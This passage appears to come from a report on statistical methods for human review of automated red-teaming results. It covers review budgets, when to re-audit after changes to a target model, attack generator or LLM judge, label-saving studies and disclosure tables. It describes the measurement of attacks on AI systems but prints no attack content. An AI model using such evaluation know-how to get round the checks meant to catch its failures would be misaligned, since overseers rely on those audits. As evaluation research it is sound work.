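Specialists change the allocation because their time costs more. Suppose each uncertain output needs a specialist, whose review costs four times as much as an ordinary one. With a budget worth 1,000 ordinary reviews, the formula would reduce the number of uncertain outputs reviewed from 209 to about 87, and the margin of error would widen to about ±0.7 points.

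Having laypeople screen the uncertain outputs first would recover some of this. If they pass 30% on to specialists, the average cost per output falls from 4 units to 1 + 0.3 × 4, or 2.2, and the budget covers about 128 uncertain outputs. Screening saves money as long as fewer than three quarters of the outputs need a specialist. Limits on how much disturbing material one person may read also raise the cost of some groups, and the company should account for that cost instead of relaxing the limits.

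### When to review again

A division of reviews that suits one version of the system may not suit the next. Different changes call for different checks:

| What changed | What may be out of date | What people should review |
|---|---|---|
| The target | Success rates and the judge's error rates | A new random sample from every group |
| The generator or its strategies | The mix of attacks and the judge's errors on them | All flagged outputs from new regions, and a sample of the rest |
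| The judge or its instructions | Which outputs belong in which group | Outputs whose verdict has changed, and a sample of apparent failures |
| The success criterion | The human labels | Labelled outputs that the new wording could affect |

Changing the judge wastes the least human work, because the old labels describe the outputs and remain valid as long as the criterion stays the same. The company can run the new judge on the 1,000 labelled outputs and compare its errors with the old judge's before paying for any new reviews. It has to keep the original selection weights, because the labelled outputs are not a simple random sample.

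A short check is enough to catch a serious breakdown. If the new judge is wrong on a quarter of outputs, 17 random reviews have a 99% chance of including at least one error, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*. Detecting a small change in the rate of missed successes would take hundreds of reviews. The company could therefore do a short check after every update and a full audit before each release.

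The check should also include the final attacks the company intends to report. *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* (2026), a paper on using models in place of laboratory tests, argues that an audit must sample from the whole process, because errors may concentrate at the stage that selects the best candidates.

The four practitioners Park and colleagues interviewed thought the auditing agents themselves needed evaluation and maintenance. They also wanted to know what an audit had covered and whether they could repeat a successful attack after a fix.

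### How much does careful selection save?

Several studies in 2025 and 2026 measured how much it helps to choose which outputs to label instead of picking them at random. With random selection, squared error is roughly inversely proportional to the number of labels, so a method that cuts squared error by 30% can match random selection with about 30% fewer labels.

| Study | Compared with | Result | Source of the correct verdicts |
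|---|---|---|---|
| Berrada and colleagues | Random sampling | 32% less squared error on average | Labelled text-classification data |
| Angelopoulos and colleagues | Using only the expensive rater | 50% to 60% lower budget in the best cases | A larger language model |
| Liu and colleagues | Random sampling | 15% to 28% fewer labels | Questions with checkable answers |
| Morikawa and colleagues | Equal numbers per group | About 7% to 14% less squared error | Labelled online comments |

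None of these tests involved red-teaming, and their labels were cleaner than a red team's are likely to be. Liu and colleagues used questions with checkable answers because disputed grades would have obscured the errors they wanted to measure. The largest saving comes from a setting where the "expensive" rater was a language model. When Angelopoulos and colleagues used human labels on a question-answering task, choosing outputs by uncertainty was only slightly better than choosing them at random at the best fixed rate.

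The office example would save much more, about two thirds of the reviews needed with random sampling. That figure depends on knowing the success rates in advance and on a judge that separates successes from failures unusually well. Until someone tests these methods on real attacks, it seems more reasonable to expect savings of 15% to 30%. Choosing whether to use reviews to find new failures or to measure known ones will often matter more than these savings.

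### What organisations disclose about their reviews

In *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, Dreadnode describes an agent whose operator decides what to probe, how to interpret the findings and how much risk is acceptable. An expert can overrule the automated classifications, and the system keeps a record. Readers also need to know how many outputs people read and how often those reviewers changed the verdict. Help Net Security warns that people can easily mistake a dashboard showing 232 critical findings for security, when some of the findings may be scorer errors.

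*Governance by Evidence* (2025), which is from outside red-teaming, gives more useful detail. Its automated pipeline searched 19,405 research papers for decision-tree models that use legally regulated kinds of data. One reviewer checked a sample of 1,000, matched to the sources in the full collection, without seeing the AI's labels or reasons. Based on this audit, the main counts were multiplied by about 0.415, so the published figures are less than half of what the pipeline produced.

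A red team could publish the same information in a short table. For the office assistant, the table would list how many outputs were in each group, how many of them reviewers read, how reviewers chose them and how many real successes they found. It would also show whether reviewers saw the judge's verdict before making their own. A reader could then recalculate the success rate and see that it depends heavily on three or four successes among the 554 apparent failures that reviewers read.
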